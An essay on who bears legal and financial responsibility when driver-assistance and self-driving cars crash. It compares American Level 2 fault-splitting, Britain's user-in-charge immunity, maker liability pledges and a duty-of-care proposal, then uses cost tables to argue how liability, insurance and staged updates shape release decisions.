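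Buyers are also suing Tesla, accusing it of deceiving them about what the cars could do. Tesla has asked a federal appeals court to stop them from suing as a group, arguing that there is no proof they all saw the statement at issue, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*. Such a case could compensate people who paid for a capability they never received, but not pedestrians injured by the cars.

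Tesla now sells FSD in Europe as "Tesla Assisted Driving", though the American name hasn't changed. Germany's transport ministry had called the old name misleading because the driver has to pay attention at all times. In return for the change, Germany is backing Tesla's bid for approval across the EU. *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's German website still advertises a car that drives "almost anywhere" under supervision and is "7x safer" than human drivers.

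The name a company gives its driving system matters when assigning blame, because the company can encourage people to trust the car through advertising and then cite the manual to hold them responsible for trusting it. A warning in the manual still has some value because it tells owners what the law requires. But a court that considers only the warning ignores what the company told customers in its advertising.

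### Three ways to move responsibility

Britain plans to protect the human from prosecution while the car drives itself. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2022) recommended a new legal role, the "user-in-charge", for a person in a position to take the controls while an authorised self-driving feature is on. Parliament included this role in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government aims to bring fully into force in the second half of 2027.

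A user-in-charge can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, for instance if it speeds or runs a red light. They don't have to watch the road, but they must be fit and qualified to drive and must take over when the car properly signals them to. If they ignore the request, they can be liable for what follows. They also remain responsible for matters such as insurance and children's seat belts.

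A company must take responsibility for each authorised feature, and regulators can fine the company or withdraw the authorisation. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission also recommended criminal penalties for companies and senior managers who conceal safety information, with heavier penalties if someone dies. These would cover a case like Cruise's false report. Under an earlier law, the victim claims from the car's insurer, which pays first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

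The immunity does not cover today's supervised cars, so someone using FSD in Britain would still be the driver. The commissions proposed making it a crime to describe such features as self-driving or to mislead drivers into thinking they needn't watch the road.

Makers can also accept responsibility. Volvo's chief executive promised in 2015 that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving itself, and Mercedes accepted responsibility for crashes while Drive Pilot was on. Such a promise can settle who pays, but national law determines whether the driver can be prosecuted. Germany lets the user of a Level 3 system look away but requires them to take over if the need is obvious, even without a request. The British commissions decided against such a duty, because a person who is allowed to watch a film can't be expected to notice what has gone wrong outside.

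William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Phil Koopman have proposed giving the "computer driver" the same duty of care as a human one, with the manufacturer paying if it breaches that duty. Someone seeking compensation from a carmaker now usually has to prove that the design was defective, which can require expensive experts and access to the software. Under the proposal, they would only have to show that the car ran a red light, for example, when a careful driver would have stopped. When a person shares the driving, Widen and Koopman would allow at least ten seconds after a request to take over before a court could blame that person for failing to respond.

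### One crash under four rules

Suppose a car is driving itself through a town at 40 mph while the person at the wheel reads a message. Without warning, the car runs a red light and injures a cyclist, whose losses come to $1 million. A careful driver would have stopped. The person at the wheel has no savings and, in the American cases, has insurance that pays at most $100,000.

| Rule | Who pays | Who could face prosecution |
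|---|---|---|
| American Level 2, with fault divided as in *Benavides* | The maker pays $330,000 and the driver's insurer $100,000, leaving the cyclist $570,000 short | The driver |
| British user-in-charge | The car's insurer pays $1 million and can seek to recover it from the maker | Not the user, for how the car drove; the company, if it hid safety information |
| Level 3, with a maker that accepts liability | The maker pays $1 million | Depends on the country's rules for Level 3 users |
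| Duty of care for the computer driver | The maker pays up to $1 million, less any share a court assigns to the person | The person, if the law required them to watch |

Under the Level 2 rule, the cyclist receives less than half the money, although a court has found two parties at fault. If the driver couldn't pay, some American states would let the cyclist collect the whole sum from the maker. In others, the cyclist would bear most of the loss if the driver was found mostly responsible.

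A maker can avoid responsibility by keeping a very capable car at Level 2. The British immunity and the Level 3 promise apply only to a car whose user may look away, so the human stays legally responsible for a Level 2 car's mistakes. The maker also saves money on engineering, because a Level 2 car doesn't need the backup systems required in a car whose user may look away. Mercedes gave cost and demand, not liability, as reasons for replacing its Level 3 system with a Level 2 one, but the change also returned responsibility to the driver.

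### Why early release looks cheap to the maker

If a maker pays for only a third of the harm its product causes, it can profit from releasing the product too early. But making it pay for all of the harm can delay the release too long. Two hypothetical features illustrate this, with all figures in millions of dollars for the first year of an early release.

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
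| Maker's profit before paying for crashes | 50 | 50 |
| Value of crashes prevented | 30 | 60 |
| Cost of crashes caused | 90 | 90 |
| Net result for everyone | −10 | +20 |
| Maker's result if it pays a third of the cost | +20 | +20 |
| Maker's result if it pays the whole cost | −40 | −40 |

A maker that pays a third of crash costs releases both features, including the one that does more harm than good, while a maker that pays all of them releases neither, and society loses the benefit of Feature B. This loss is the serious part of the Chamber's argument. It happens because courts charge a company for the crashes its product causes, but nobody pays the company for those it prevents.

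The maker could solve this by also insuring the cars. If it charged premiums based on how often people crash without the feature, then paid for every crash, whoever caused it, it would gain from each crash the feature prevented and lose from each one it caused. It would therefore lose $10 million on Feature A and make $20 million on Feature B. In practice, competition would push premiums down, but customers would then pay more for a feature that made their insurance cheaper. Tesla already sells car insurance in some American states.

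Shifting all liability to the maker could also make drivers less careful. An owner who can watch television without legal risk has less reason to watch the road, so a user-in-charge's immunity would be a bad rule for a Level 2 car. But the threat of prosecution has limited effect on someone who has driven for years without seeing the car make a serious mistake. Tesla, by contrast, can change the attention checks in two million cars with one update. A court can hold the driver responsible for using a phone and the maker responsible for a design that makes this easy, and it makes sense to do both.

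### Whether liability can replace a delay

Liability appeals to supporters of early release because it lets a company put its car on the road without waiting for permission. The prospect of paying for crashes gives the company a reason to start small, monitor the results and withdraw the car if they are bad. The company usually knows more about the risks than a regulator does, so it may also choose better precautions.

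Liability can deter a company only if the company expects to pay. Many victims never learn that automation was on, and Tesla redacts its public crash reports. If only one crash in six leads to a payment, that payment has to be six times the harm for the company to take the full cost into account. Tesla's total in *Benavides* is 5.7 times its share of the compensation. The jury didn't calculate it this way, but that multiple would be about right if roughly one in six such crashes led to compensation. If Tesla persuades the court to accept its reading of the cap, the multiple falls to four.

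The sum is also small compared with Tesla's income from the feature. If all 1.74 million paying FSD users paid the American subscription price of $99 a month, Tesla would collect $243 million in about six weeks. The real income is different because many users paid once instead, but a single verdict of this size is unlikely to change the company's plans, though a long series of them might. Electrek estimates Tesla's exposure to lawsuits at up to $14.5 billion.

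Courts are slow as well. The jury reached its verdict more than six years after Benavides died, and the appeal is still undecided. By the time of the verdict, Tesla had replaced the software many times and sold millions more cars. A start-up might have gone bankrupt in that time, and its founders would lose the same amount whether its cars had killed ten people or a hundred.

Compulsory insurance would act faster, because an insurer can raise the price or refuse cover as soon as claims increase. It would also ensure money for victims. But insurers need to know how far the cars have driven with the feature on and how often they crashed, the same information companies withhold from NHTSA. A government could require makers to insure each feature and give insurers those figures from the first day of sale, without delaying its release.

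Even then, liability would do more to prevent ordinary crashes than rare disasters. An insurer can learn from a hundred small claims that a new version brakes too late, but it has no claims history for a fault that hasn't appeared yet. If a faulty update reached a million cars overnight, the harm could exceed both the insurance and the company's assets before anyone filed a claim. Releasing the update in stages would limit that harm.
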